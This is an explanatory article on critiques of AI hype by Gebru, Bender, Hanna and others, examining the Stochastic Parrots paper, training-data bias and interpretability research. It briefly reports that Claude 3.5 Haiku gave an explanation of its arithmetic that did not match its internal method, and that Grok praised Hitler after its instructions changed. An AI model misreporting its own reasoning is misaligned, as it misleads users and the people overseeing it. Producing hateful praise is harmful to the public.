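# Critiques of AI hype and of AI research agendas by Timnit Gebru and others

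## What is the critique, and who makes it?

Since about 2020, a loose group of computer scientists, linguists, sociologists and philosophers has argued that the artificial intelligence (AI) industry misleads the public by exaggerating what its systems are and what they will become. They also argue that the industry pulls research in the wrong direction, that researchers should work on the harm these systems do to people now, and that too few firms and funders decide what the field studies. The group's best-known member is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI.

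In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, a Democracy Now! broadcast of 1 October 2026, Gebru accused Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She said they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. In a CNN interview in late 2026, reported by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, she objected that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the power of a few companies.

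### How the claims support one another

The critics argue that when investors, ministers and newspaper readers believe a company is close to building a machine that can do nearly anything, money and regulatory attention go to that future machine. Face recognition errors and underpaid data labellers then seem like minor problems on the way to it. The critics want researchers to look instead at existing products and the people harmed by their faults. They attribute the neglect of these problems to funding. The firms that profit from the exaggeration also own the computing power and the data, and employ many of the people able to check the claims. Their control over research protects the exaggeration, which in turn brings them more money.

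A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A system could be as capable as its maker advertises and still discriminate. Concentration of power would be more worrying if systems were that capable, so the complaint about power does not depend on the complaint about exaggeration. Even if systems are weaker than advertised, it does not follow that research should serve people harmed now. That conclusion also requires believing that effort is scarce and that the feared future harm is either improbable or less urgent.

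In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan deliberately separates the harm of AI hype from the accuracy of its claims, which he considers beside the point. He argues that hype is a problem because it helps what he calls AI entrenchment, in which the industry gathers power and resources, AI spreads quickly across sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. He therefore wants people to organise against the companies, and doubts that teaching them how the technology works will do much. No benchmark result can refute this version of the critique, but setting accuracy aside also weakens it. A defender of the industry can reply that rapid adoption of something that works is ordinary commercial success, and Green then has to win the argument on democratic grounds alone.

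### The technology and its disputed names

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token, written p(next token | text so far). During training, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text. At each position they compute a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. A procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the average penalty. To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

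Training a model only to predict text produces a program that continues text, not an assistant that follows instructions. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on example answers, ratings from paid workers, and problems whose answers they can check. In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of their 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender say this is why companies show off their models in programming and mathematics. Both fields are prestigious as peaks of human intellect, and both have answers that can be checked, which makes tuning easier. The observation is fair, but it leaves open how well abilities tuned on checkable problems carry over to work without checkable answers.

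Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the essay, attributes the overestimation of language models to their readers. A language has form (sounds, letters, word order) and meaning. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models manipulate only form, and that people who meet fluent text imagine a mind behind it by reflex, because until now there always was one. Her 2021 paper with Gebru and others gave this view its nickname, the stochastic parrot. Opponents answer that a program may have to represent what a text is about to predict it really well. Gebru also criticizes the training text. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview from August, she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and calls even Wikipedia overwhelmingly Western and male.

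The term "artificial intelligence" is itself contested. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender recounts that John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. She argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She told National Geographic that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money" (Tech Policy Lab, *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026).

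Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The field has no agreed definition; OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Gebru and Bender argue that announcements of an imminent, dangerous superintelligence rest on neither sound scientific method nor engineering practice. The lack of a clear definition does make such announcements hard to test. But much of the work on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the label, since a model that breaks into computer networks is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it general.

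### AI ethics and AI safety

Outsiders often confuse the two research communities in this dispute. AI ethics researchers ask whom a system harms, who chose to put it into use, and who is accountable for the result. One of their standard methods is the audit. For example, they run a face analysis program on photographs of people whose skin tone and gender they have recorded, then compare the error rates for each group. They also interview the workers who label data, read through the text and images that companies use to train models, and trace how a product ended up in a police station or a benefits office.

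AI safety researchers study how highly capable systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They worry about people misusing a system, systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and humans losing control. Some test models on dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. Others study a model's inner workings, develop training methods that should make it more reliable, or reason about systems that nobody has built. Only part of the community studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, has funded a large share of the work.

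Ethics and safety researchers rely on different kinds of evidence. Ethics researchers can usually point to someone who lost a job, was refused a loan or spent a night in a police cell. Safety researchers have to extrapolate from experiments on today's models to later ones, and critics distrust that inference. Safety researchers reply that waiting for victims is the wrong method when the harm would be irreversible.

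In September 2026 the disagreement reached the evening news. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC. Bender objected to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She said they believe people from the industry whether they promise salvation or doom, but set critics apart as sceptics. She has a point about airtime. But the charge that people warn of doom because fear sells products fits a chief executive raising money much better than it fits Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak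 more freely about the dangers. A sincere belief may still be false, but showing that requires arguments about AI rather than about who profits.

### The people

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa with Eritrean parents and fled at fifteen during the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The United States eventually gave her asylum. She earned three degrees at Stanford, the last a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. She worked as an engineer at Apple and a researcher at Microsoft before joining Google in 2018. At the main AI conference in 2016, she had counted herself the only Black woman among some 8,500 people, and she founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. She lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper on language models. She says that Google fired her, while Google maintained that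 she had resigned, as taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis* notes. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute whose researchers work from several countries.

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who specialises in language, started Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell too, in early 2021. She later joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as its chief ethics scientist. Much of her best-known work is on documentation, including the proposal she led for model cards, which are short standard reports on what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people.

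Alex Hanna, a sociologist, worked on the same team as Gebru, resigned after Gebru's departure and became DAIR's director of research. She studies why people believe AI hype. On the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, she described it as appealing to the fear of missing out, both in managers with competitors and in students with classmates. Bender teaches linguistics at the University of Washington. She and Hanna host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which reached its 78th episode in May 2026, and wrote *The AI Con*, a book for general readers that critiques the industry's marketing.

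Émile Torres is a philosopher who studies the history and ethics of human extinction. Torres once wrote as a supporter of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, but later turned against it. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies that, they argue, drive the pursuit of AGI.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the audit famous. In 2018 she and Gebru showed that commercial face analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and she founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign on such findings. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Dublin, examines training data. In 2020 she and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynist labels in a widely used image collection, which MIT then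 withdrew. Meredith Whittaker spent more than a decade at Google, helped to organise the staff walkout of 2018, co-founded the AI Now Institute and in 2022 became president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. Her main subject is industrial power, meaning who owns the data and computers and who has the customers.

Several of these people have worked together on a team, at an institute or as co-authors, and Gebru wrote a cover endorsement for *The AI Con*. Their agreement on a point is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. The same is true of any close group of researchers, including those in AI safety.

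The critics don't agree on everything. Bender and Hanna would rather drop the term "AI" altogether. El País reports that they prefer to speak of machines for generating synthetic content, and that their book opens by calling AI a con. According to taz, DAIR wants to build an alternative to the big companies' way of making the technology, not to abolish it. Mitchell returned to work in the industry. Gebru seems to stand between these positions. She builds and studies AI systems herself, but in a November podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) reports her view that the industry's giant data centres are not really necessary.

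The critics' split over the dangers of AI matters more. Bender and Hanna see no reason to expect an apocalypse. According to a review in the design magazine Eye, they argue that "doomers" help the "boosters" by exaggerating the importance of the sector, and ignore the threats it already poses to people and the planet. Gebru also considers the warnings of extinction overblown. Mitchell argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents, because the risk to people grows as users hand over control. That view doesn't require believing in superintelligence, but it treats the growing abilities of AI systems as a hazard in their own right, and many safety researchers would agree with it. Torres takes extinction seriously as a subject but objects to the moral calculations that longtermists apply to it. Whittaker's argument would hold even if the models became much more capable.

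### Gebru's standing in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of the year's four laureates. Journalists often call the prize the alternative Nobel, though it has no connection with the Nobel Foundation. The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for "pioneering digital technology rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026). The jury chose from 200 nominations from 72 countries, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

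The foundation rewards people who resist concentrated power. Its citation addresses the critics' claim about power but not their claim about exaggeration, and the foundation passed no judgement on whether language models understand text or whether forecasts of AGI are sound. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Frauen gegen mächtige Systeme*, the foundation also credits DAIR with documenting harm in everyday life before leading developers began to issue their own warnings, a reason that bears on the dispute with AI safety.

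Gebru's first book, *Deep Unlearning*, is part memoir and part manifesto. Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru’s AI Clarion Call* (2024) announced it as *The View from Somewhere*, due in autumn 2026, and quoted her on "the centralization of power by a few men in Silicon Valley". According to Brittle Paper (2026), a magazine of African literature, Atria/One Signal will publish it in the United States on 16 February 2027. The magazine describes how the young Gebru took refuge in science and mathematics from the injustice she saw elsewhere, then met the same biases at Apple, Microsoft and Google. Verso will publish the British edition on 2 March 2027, with the subtitle *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*.

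## What did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue, and how has it held up?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the critics' most cited text and the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. It asks whether language models can get too big. Its other two authors were Angelina McMillan-Major, from Bender's university, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. It covers models from 2019 to early 2021, the largest of which had 1.57 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and was published twenty months before ChatGPT's release. It makes several independent arguments, and later work has supported some much more than others.

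### Energy, and who pays for it

"Stochastic Parrots" argued that researchers should consider a model's environmental impact before anything else. Its main figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated that developing a single translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Nearly all of the 284 tonnes came from neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the one that performs best.

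Bender and colleagues used the figure to ask whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The Maldives may be largely under water by 2100, and floods had just affected 800,000 people in Sudan.

Google replied a month later with *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). Google had run the original search, so Patterson and colleagues knew what it had involved. The 2019 team had assumed that the program tested each design on the full translation task, but it used a much smaller stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. The estimate was 18.7 times too high for an organisation with average equipment, which leaves about 15 tonnes, and 88 times too high for Google, where the search had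 emitted 3.2 tonnes. Seven of the nine authors worked for Google, and one of them, Jeff Dean, had defended the company's objections to the parrots paper. But the correction doesn't depend on how Google counts the clean electricity it buys, since the figure is 3.2 tonnes with or without that adjustment. A team also runs such a search once for a type of problem and then reuses the design. Newspapers had reported the 284 tonnes as the cost of training one model, and the parrots paper could lead readers to the same mistake because it attributes them to "the training procedure".

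The reply also contained a worse figure than the one it demolished. Patterson and colleagues calculate training energy as

energy (kWh) = hours × processors × average watts per processor × overhead ÷ 1000

where the overhead is a factor for cooling and other losses in the data centre. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 14.8 days on 10,000 processors drawing 330 watts each, with an overhead of 1.10, which comes to nearly 1.3 million kWh. At the American average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, that is 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed estimate and about three return flights of a whole passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. A Google model with more than three times as many parameters, GShard-600B, used about a fiftieth of the energy, because it activates only 0.25 per cent of its parameters for each token. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to environmental cost, which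 is awkward for a paper whose title asks about size.

Training that emits 552 tonnes is hardly a researcher's main worry. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates of 37 to 58 million tonnes for Bitcoin in 2021. They also quote a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that running finished models, which takes more energy than training them, makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the machine-learning workload. Bender and colleagues had warned about this energy use too, but neither paper measured it. Patterson and colleagues added that the feared explosion in data-centre energy use had not happened, but the building boom after ChatGPT soon made that reassurance out of date. The complaint about fairness does not depend on the figure and would apply to 3 tonnes as well, though emissions that small would make no difference to anyone in the Maldives.

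### Whose words go into the training data

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web need not represent humanity, because people are left out at every stage between writing and the training set. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 by following links that Reddit users had posted, and in a 2016 Pew survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the big sites. Others, such as older bloggers who discuss age discrimination, write where few pages link to them, so the programs that collect web text by following links are less likely to find their writing.

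The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Reddit's users chose the links but mostly didn't write the linked pages, so the survey describes who selected the text, in one country and one year. The Wikipedia figures do concern writers, but "Stochastic Parrots" still infers mainly from who takes part online that the data over-represent white supremacist and misogynist views. It also cites one direct count, in which researchers found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data.

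"Stochastic Parrots" makes a more specific argument about filtering. Google's researchers cleaned a large web collection called C4 by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", most of them about sex. The list removes pornography, but by banning words such as "twink" it also removes pages that gay people write for one another, along with text in which a group reclaims a slur. The paper did not measure this effect, but later in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4 and found that the list had removed 42 per cent of the documents whose English resembled African American usage, and about 6 per cent of those in white American English. The critics were right about this, and the problem was larger than their own example suggests.

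"Stochastic Parrots" was wrong about what it called value-lock, in which a model keeps the language of its training text while social movements change how people discuss a subject. During the Black Lives Matter protests, for instance, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and returned to articles about earlier cases. The paper argued that even large corporations could probably not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now release new models several times a year and let them search the web while answering. They also use further training and standing instructions to change how a model handles contested subjects. A model's values turned out to be easy to change for the few people with access. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts after the company had altered its instructions.

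"Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem of a dataset that has grown too large for anyone to describe after the fact. It recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. No leading company accepted this limit, and some became more secretive. OpenAI listed GPT-3's data sources but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Large datasets can also hide harmful material. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images that had been public for over a year. He could find them because the collection was open, and outsiders have no comparable way to inspect the data used to train a commercial chatbot.

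This matters because models pick up the associations in their data. The paper cites tests in which BERT, a Google model from 2018, linked phrases about disabled people with negative words. In other tests it cites, several models showed more bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups than the sum of the biases against each group. Developers have since trained their models to avoid such output. Anthropic reported bias scores close to zero for its 2025 models on BBQ, a set of questions about short ambiguous stories. In one story, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the correct answer to which of them was uncomfortable using the phone is that there isn't enough information to tell.

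Bias that nobody asks about directly has proved harder to remove. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models similar statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. When asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave favourable descriptions. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of word associations for eight models trained to avoid open bias, and found common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. "Stochastic Parrots" helps to explain the gap between these results and the companies' scores, because it warns that auditors find only the kinds of bias they think to test for, usually American ones, and that the programs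 used to score text for toxicity are themselves biased. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and independent testers rarely catch up with one release before the next, so the size of the problem in late-2026 models is uncertain.

### The octopus

The paper's title rests on an argument that Bender had made a year earlier with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) formalize Bender's distinction between form and meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Intents concern things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!", a bank account, or a world that the speaker has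 imagined. Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only text gets the expressions but never the intents, and that more text does not help because the intents are not in it.

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, O sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do when A wrote about ropes and nails, and A takes this for understanding. But when a bear attacks A and she begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks, O can't help, because he can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

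Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and its suggestions included placing the sticks over one's head. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. That prediction had already failed when their conference opened in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

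How much this damages the argument depends on how one reads it. It was wrong as a forecast of what models trained on text would never do, but it is harder to refute as a claim about pure form, partly because Bender and Koller concede so much. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. They also grant that code on the web contains unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input and so provide a little information about meaning. Developers now train language models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the premise that models learn from form alone no longer describes the products. Bender nevertheless maintains her view of them in *Artificial Intelligence*. In Bender (2024), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, she summarizes the argument as "What's not in the training data can't be 'learned' by the model."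 That is true if learning means storing what one has seen. But people also infer things that their evidence doesn't state, and the dispute is over whether language models do something similar.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence about how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and American infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a machine can learn from vastly more text than any child hears.

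### What researchers have found inside the models

In the parrots paper, Bender and colleagues use the argument from form to claim that a language model lacks an intention to communicate, a model of the world and a model of the reader's mind. They conclude that it stitches word forms together "without any reference to meaning". Of the three claims, the one about a model of the world is the one experiments have tested best. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network computes internally, use probes, among other tools. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it runs. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

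Kenneth Li and colleagues did both in 2022 with a network they had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Their probes could recover the state of each square from the activations, and when they altered the internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered one. Training on sequences alone had produced a model of what the sequences described. But Othello is a tiny world whose moves completely determine the position, and no text determines the state of an island in that way.

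Later studies examined commercial language models, and in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the computation in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared before the model answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidates for a line's last word were active before it had produced the first. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One finding also favours the critics. Asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, although internally it had used a quite different method. A reader who believed the explanation would have been misled, much as Bender warns.

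In July 2026 another Anthropic team, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the matrix of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The tool measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The team argues that the representations of these concepts work like the global workspace of neuroscience, a small stock of information that the brain makes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic.

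Anthropic invited outside comments on the study, including Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Both are eminent neuroscientists, but they helped develop the theory that inspired the study, and the team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions, while they wrote. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, is a more detached check. It notes that the result doesn't show that Claude has subjective experiences, or that it lacks them. Whether a language model is a stochastic parrot doesn't depend on that, because a system could represent what a text is about without experiencing anything.

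Bender's latest article came out eleven days before the Anthropic paper, so it addresses claims about ability in general. Bender objects that researchers extrapolate from scores on finite test sets. She writes that without a theory of how a system produces right answers, talk of "reasoning" is unsupported, and people may simply be reading reasoning into a model of word distributions. It is fair to ask for such a theory, and interpretability researchers are trying to provide one. The Dallas experiment gives a small piece of it by identifying an intermediate step and showing what happens when that step changes.

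Bender and Koller had already argued in 2020 that a model's internal representations capture similarity between words, which is only a weak reflection of meaning, and that they are not communicative intents. On their definition of meaning, the second point still holds, because researchers have found nothing inside a network that amounts to wanting to tell someone something. Others define meaning differently, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. People can talk sensibly about quarks, for example, without ever having pointed at one. The empirical part of the parrot claim, that these systems only recombine forms they have seen, now looks false for large models. Whether the models mean anything by their sentences remains open, and the answer may depend more on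 how meaning is defined than on any experiment.

### Which harms depend on the answer

Most of the paper's warnings don't depend on its claim that language models lack understanding. Power stations emit the same carbon whether or not a model understands text. An undocumented dataset and a filter that deletes gay people's pages are faults in how people built the system. Bender and colleagues also cite researchers who extracted personal information from a model's training data and found larger models more susceptible. Two other dangers get worse if models represent meaning well. The paper describes how extremists could use GPT-3, which could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, to fill recruitment boards with imaginary supporters. A more capable model would make those supporters more persuasive. A system with a detailed model of society may also apply society's stereotypes more consistently.

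The danger of trusting fluent text depends more on how reliable the system is than on whether it understands language. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The harm required only an error that readers had no way of noticing. Greater accuracy makes such cases rarer, but it also gives people less reason to check. "Stochastic Parrots" also argues that nobody is accountable for synthetic text as an author is for a letter. But a company can accept that responsibility, or a law can impose it, regardless of how the model works.

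One argument does depend on the claim that language models don't understand language. The authors thought that research on language had gone "down the garden path". About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from the main conferences cited BERT, yet its success on one test of reasoning fell to chance when researchers removed the verbal clues it had exploited. If language models cannot lead to understanding, the effort was largely wasted. This argument has held up worst, since the same approach later produced systems that do far more than pass such tests. It still has some merit for languages with little written text, where the authors wanted methods that work on small, carefully chosen collections of text.

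"Stochastic Parrots" directed most of its advice at researchers, urging them to report energy use and to study how systems achieve their scores instead of chasing higher ones. Patterson and colleagues agreed that researchers should report energy use. The paper also recommended holding a "pre-mortem" before starting a project, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. It asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text to make it detectable, and Google has since watermarked text from its Gemini models. It also repeated Strubell and colleagues' appeal to governments to pay for shared computing so that academics can take part. Bender addressed funders directly in 2024. She considers computer science overfunded, and objects that a US government programme on fairness in AI, run jointly with Amazon, required lead researchers from computer science departments.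 She fears that computer scientists will declare law or medicine solved by models she regards as parrots. Her argument doesn't depend on that view of the models, because someone who knows medicine has to check the advice of a good system too.

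## What do the critics mean by AI hype?

In ordinary use, hype means loud and excessive promotion. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna add urgency to the definition, describing hype as inflating a product, technique or person while pressing the audience to buy or invest early or else miss out. They think AI hype differs from other marketing because it ties a commercial goal to a popular fantasy about machines with minds.

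The critics use "hype" for four kinds of statement. Sellers claim that a product works when it doesn't. Companies and journalists describe software with words made for people, such as "thinks" or "hallucinates". Executives announce that AI is inevitable, and forecasters promise or warn of godlike machines. Anyone with access to a product can test the seller's claim, but a forecast about 2031 can't be checked until then. A word like "thinks" implies abilities that the writer hasn't explicitly claimed. And if enough people believe that a technology is inevitable, they may act in ways that bring it about.

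### Products that don't do what the seller says

In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, Bender and Hanna tell several stories in which someone oversells a system, people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. Tesla sells driver-assistance software under the name "Full Self-Driving", although the driver has to supervise it. On Thanksgiving Day 2022, Elon Musk announced that it was available, and hours later a Tesla using it was in an eight-car pile-up on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland.

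Some of their stories fit less well. In 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught at Texas A&M University, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, believed the answer and gave the whole class incomplete grades. OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as a detector of its own writing. Bender and Hanna could reply that the marketing of chatbots as knowledgeable machines misled him, but that is a vaguer charge than a false claim about a product. Bender does explain how such an impression spreads. Sellers call unrelated systems AI, so a chatbot's fluency makes chess engines and face recognition programs look cleverer than they are.

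### Human words for software

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about his colleagues' vocabulary. He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott said the programmer should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. He called names like "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics.

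Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, apply his complaint to current descriptions of AI. They object to "reasoning", and even to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They prefer to describe what people use a system to do, its inputs and outputs, and whether it is good for a purpose rather than "good at" something. GeekWire reports that Bender and Hanna also avoid "hallucination" for false output because the word implies that the program perceives things. Chatbot makers reinforce this impression by having chatbots call themselves "I". Bender told the podcast Voices of VR that chatbots do this only because programmers chose it.

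Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated more competence with the label "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems", which supports the claim that the name helps sell the technology. But McDermott considered the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", so researchers can justify their words with evidence. Experiments like the one on Claude, in which changing an intermediate step changed the answer, provide some, and they make "reasoning" easier to justify in some cases than "wants" or "feels". The critics' own replacements aren't neutral either. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", and Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that she chose "extrude" because "it's a little gross". A buyer learns no more about what the software can do from that phrase than from "intelligent assistant".

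### Inevitability and godlike machines

Bender uses the phrase "citations to the future" for admitting a product's faults and pointing to the next version. She told KQED that nobody excuses a car's fuel consumption because a later model will do better. She thinks AI is the only technology that people judge this way, but investors also judge fusion power and new drugs almost entirely by what they might become. Her point is much stronger for a school or hospital, which has to use the version it buys.

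Bender calls talk of AI's inevitability a bid "to steal our agency", because people who think they have no choice won't bargain. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms governing the use of generative AI, so their employers evidently had a choice about how to introduce it. The strike is a good answer to a manager who says that resistance is pointless, but a weaker answer to a government minister who says that a country cannot keep the technology out while its rivals adopt it.

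The grandest forecasts come with dates. In a clip that Hendrix (2026) plays in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. Other forecasts are fearful. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked participants in a forum for their p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Their answers ran from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna consider p(doom) a fantasy in mathematical notation. They are right that it isn't based on data about past extinctions, and the wide range of answers shows that the participants had no common method. Still, people also put probabilities on wars and elections that will happen only once, and someone can honestly use a number to express how worried they are without measuring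 anything.

Bender and Hanna argue that the optimists ("boosters") and the pessimists ("doomers") differ only in the outcome they predict. Both groups, they say, believe that AI is a single thing, that it is imminent and that nobody can stop it.

### Doom as advertising

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' picture of extraordinary change but replaces the benefits with dangers. He was mostly criticizing journalists and academics who, he thought, had believed social media companies' boasts about manipulating users and then warned the public of the danger.

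Bender and Hanna argue that warnings of AI catastrophe are also hype, because saying that a system could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps the public in awe of the product. Their best example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, and newspapers reported that the AI was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Whatever OpenAI intended, its caution brought GPT-2 far more attention than a routine release would have.

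One episode of good publicity doesn't show that companies issue warnings to get publicity, and warnings also carry risks for a company because they invite regulators and lawsuits. Vinsel's term can apply to the critics as well. Bender cites scholars who liken the AI companies to colonial empires that impose their own understanding of the world. Anyone who says the technology has that much power and also calls it a parlour trick should explain how it can be both. The usual answer is that the power belongs to the companies and depends more on their money and customers than on the quality of the software.

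### Who gains, and who escapes blame

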